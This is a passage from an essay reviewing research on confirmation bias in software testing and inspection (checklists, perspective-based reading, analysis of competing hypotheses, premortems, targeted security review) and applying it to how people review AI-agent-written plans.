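The best-replicated experiment on this habit was first run in Oulu, Finland, where 42 master's students designed tests for an app that recommends music and concerts. The researchers listed 18 tests that followed directly from the specification and 50 that went beyond it. Every student covered a larger share of the 18 than of the 50, even though their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think of tests beyond the specification. General encouragement was clearly not enough, but we can't tell whether it helped a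 little because there was no unencouraged group for comparison.

Half of the students had 30 minutes and half had 60, which made no detectable difference. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) then combined this experiment with three replications. The bias appeared again, and time pressure made it significantly worse in the joint results.

Deadlines also have benefits. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people testing software by hand under time pressure found fewer flaws overall but more for the time they spent. In another experiment, on buying software, people searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to write down the reasons for their choice.

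It is less clear whether experience protects testers. Calikli and Bener gave people in the software industry adapted versions of Wason's two tasks and found that experience in development or testing had no effect on bias, although people with better logical reasoning showed less of it. Teasley and colleagues did find that expertise helped, perhaps because they studied actual testing rather than reasoning about puzzles.

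Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm surveyed 60 practitioners for *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*. Of these, 87% called biases and preconceptions a cause for concern in testing, and 70% said these influenced their own judgement. Even so, 35 of the 60 estimated that at most a quarter of their tests were negative. That proportion may sometimes be right, because a program has to do its basic job before its handling of strange inputs matters.

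Using an AI system to test software may not remove confirmation bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0, a model long since superseded, also favoured tests that followed the specification.

### Checklists and assigned perspectives

In a software inspection, people read a document or program to find defects before anyone relies on it. Many inspectors get no guidance on how to read, an approach known as ad hoc reading. Others get a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the agent make a backup before every change?"

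*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes several weaknesses of checklists. The questions usually come from past defects, so they direct attention away from new kinds of defect. Checklists often have too many questions and little explanation of how to find the answers. Inspectors also don't have to record how they reached an answer, so nobody else can check it.

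*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) summarises experiments comparing checklists with ad hoc reading. In one, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several others found no significant difference.

Perspective-based reading gives each inspector a task and the viewpoint of someone who will use the document. An inspector reading as a tester might have to write test cases, which is hard to do without noticing gaps. For the disk-space plan, one reviewer could read as the engineer who must recover a deleted file, and write out the recovery steps. Another could read as the fraud investigator and list the files he has opened this month. In the selection task, a role changed which cards people looked at. Here reviewers must also write something, so they can't finish by reading the plan and finding it reasonable.

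Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with checklists in three studies with a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Pairs of inspectors found more defects in program code with perspective-based reading and spent less effort per defect. The studies were quasi-experiments without full random assignment, so other differences between the conditions could have affected the results.

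Not every study has found this advantage. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the available experiments on inspection teams. For requirements documents, which set out what a system must do, perspective-based reading was more effective than ad hoc reading but less effective than checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong indicators of researcher bias, so the published results may overstate how well the researchers' favoured methods work. Among 59 students who inspected software designs, perspective-based reading and checklists each uncovered about 70% of the defects.

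The comparison with ad hoc reading is better supported, since a replication reported in *Empirical investigation of perspective-based reading* confirmed that assigned perspectives helped both individuals and teams. A company whose reviewers now read plans without guidance therefore has some reason to try either method, but a company that already uses a good checklist has little reason to replace it with perspectives.

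### Scoring evidence by what it contradicts

Analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure Richards Heuer developed for American intelligence, seems designed to counter the tendency Wason described to look for confirming evidence. Analysts list every plausible explanation and judge each one by the evidence against it. The method became part of official guidance in the United States and Britain. A 2004 American law, passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, had already made structured techniques of this kind mandatory.

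Suppose some payment records have vanished overnight and an analyst has three hypotheses about the cause. She lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She then adds up only the negative scores for each hypothesis, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks first.

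| Evidence | The agent deleted them | The disk failed | An intruder deleted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran a clean-up job that night | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only records over ninety days old are missing | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| The disk reports no errors | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The agent's log shows no deletion | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−1** | **−4** | **0** |

The matrix gives her good reason to reject disk failure, which she might otherwise have kept as the most familiar explanation. But it also ranks an intruder as the top explanation, although no evidence points to one. An intruder could have done almost anything, so almost no evidence counts against that explanation.

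Calculating with probabilities gives a different answer. Suppose the clean-up job runs one night in ten. The chance that it ran that night is then 100% if it deleted the records and 10% if an intruder did. Suppose also the chance that only old records are missing is 90% for the agent and 50% for an intruder, and the chance that the agent's log shows no deletion is 20% and 90% respectively. Multiplying gives 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the agent and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 for an intruder. If the two were equally likely before this evidence, the agent is now four times as likely as an intruder to be responsible. The matrix did not show this because the method discards supporting evidence. The method also leaves out how common agent errors and intrusions are.

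*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) suggests that the scoring rule may come from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. One counterexample refutes a general rule such as the payments constraint, but one inconsistent fact seldom refutes a claim about a particular event, such as what happened to the missing records.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial of the method. Fifty British analysts, half of whom had just had half a day's training in it, had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the languages he spoke. The correct probabilities were 46% for the most likely tribe and 31% for the next.

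| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took account of the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts looked more thorough but were correct about as often as the others. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit of more than 20 percentage points, or a harm of similar size. Many of the trained analysts also didn't follow the method. Only five relied solely on evidence that was inconsistent with a hypothesis, as they had been trained to do, and nine reached a final conclusion that contradicted their own analysis. The task may also have put the method at a disadvantage by supplying exact probabilities, which the method can't use.

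Mandel and colleagues report probability estimates from the same 50 analysts, so their study is not a replication. Trained analysts were better at judging which evidence was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate than those of untrained analysts. Statistical correction helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging the estimates of several analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

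Other trials give the method little more support. Whitesmith tested the version taught to British analysts and reported in 2019 that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2008 study of 24 people by Lehner and colleagues, the method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

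These results show that a procedure can make people record contrary evidence without improving their conclusions. They don't show that looking for contrary evidence is useless. A company that asked reviewers to fill in such a matrix for every AI-written plan would get more paperwork to inspect, and might wrongly treat that paperwork as evidence of better judgement.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

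Project teams often use a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before work begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading them out, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

For the disk-space plan, the leader might say, "It is a month from now, and deleting those files has turned out to be a disaster. What happened?" Someone who saw no problem with the plan now has to think of one, and colleagues can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Nobody has to argue alone against the group, as a devil's advocate does.

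Klein supported the premortem with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. People gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether they looked forwards or backwards in time. The study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct, so it doesn't support the claim, often made by advocates of the premortem, that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome. A reviewer could list more reasons for a plan's failure and still miss its real flaw.

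In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic using different methods. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods, which included listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but an experiment with a single plan can't show whether the premortem lowers confidence more for flawed plans than for sound ones.

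The premortem also resembles the what-if questions that Ghosh and colleagues asked about AI-written plans. Those questions did worse than questions about assumptions. But a premortem doesn't specify the cause of the failure, so it could lead people to notice something the plan omits. Nobody seems to have compared premortems with what-if questions on AI-written plans.

### Naming the kind of fault

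People using the analysis of competing hypotheses or a premortem are asked to doubt a conclusion without being told what might be wrong with it. In code review experiments, telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for has produced much larger gains, although nobody seems to have compared all three methods on the same material.

Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security faults. It could write a user's unencrypted password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. One group got ordinary instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security. Two of these three also got a security checklist. One got a general checklist, and the other got a short one with only questions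 relevant to this code.

| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with seven relevant questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper says the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a fault, but this figure is an odds ratio. About 24% of people with ordinary instructions found at least one fault, compared with 72% in the other three groups combined, so the chance of finding one tripled. That increase is still far larger than most interventions on reviewers have achieved. It is also hard to explain as mere suspicion, because participants had to identify the actual fault, not just reject the code. But all the code was faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction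 would lead people to report security faults that don't exist.

Several people with ordinary instructions said they had been thinking about other things, such as whether the code was well organised. They needed a reason to consider security, not a reason to dislike the code. The instruction may also have suggested that there was something to find, which would make checking seem more worthwhile. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

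The checklists added no detectable benefit, even when every question was relevant. Many of the remaining misses occurred because participants lacked knowledge that the questions didn't supply. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. Similarly, a reviewer can answer "yes" to "Is the backup adequate?" because she doesn't know that the backup is on the disk the agent is about to wipe.

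An earlier experiment by Braz and three colleagues, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), shows how much familiarity matters. Some of its 146 developers reviewed code that was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack that involves typing a database command into an input field. Others reviewed code that failed to check a quantity properly, a fault with the same root cause but no famous attack associated with it. In an ordinary review, 65% found the first fault and 21% found the second. The researchers then told those who had missed the fault that the code was vulnerable and asked them to look again. This time 46% found the SQL injection fault, but only 13% found the less familiar one. No group looked again without a warning, so part of the gain may come from the second look itself.

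Naiakshina and colleagues found a similar effect when people wrote code instead of reviewing it. They asked 40 computer science students to program a way of storing passwords, but told only half of them to make it secure. Twelve of the 20 students told to do so added some protection, and none of the others did. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on one research team or one piece of code.

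Inspectors can also divide the classes of defect among themselves. In defect-based reading, each inspector gets questions about one class and instructions for finding it. Laitenberger and colleagues describe five experiments on requirements documents. Three, including one with professionals, favoured this method, and two with students did not. A meta-analysis of all five found a significant overall benefit, but its size was very uncertain.

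A narrow target doesn't always help. In an experiment by Cheng and Jeffery, students who followed questions about particular parts of a system, such as its inputs and files, found fewer defects on average than students who read without guidance. Cheng and Jeffery thought differences in experience had distorted the result. Another possible reason is that the questions directed students to parts of the system rather than to a type of problem, as the security instruction did.

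The security instruction may also have drawn attention away from other faults. Braz and colleagues couldn't test this, because they removed every other fault from their code. The 2021 experiment included an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants missed in the first review. Nobody reported it when they looked again after the security warning. This is consistent with the warning having narrowed their attention, but they might also have missed the bug on a second reading without the warning.

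Suppose 50 of every 1,000 code changes have a security fault and 100 have some other fault. If the instruction raises detection of security faults from 24% to 72%, reviewers find 24 more of them. To cancel out this gain, they would have to miss 24 more of the other faults, for instance by finding 26% of them instead of 50%. A smaller loss would still leave the company better off, unless the other faults did more damage than the security faults.

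For the disk-space plan, the equivalent instruction is "look for a file that somebody still needs", which is much more specific than "be critical" or "consider what could go wrong". A company that has lost a needed file before would know to include this instruction. It could give that task to one reviewer and ask another to check whether the deleted files can be recovered, so that neither has to look for everything at once. But if a plan is unlike any the company has seen, it may not know any better than the reviewer which flaw to name.
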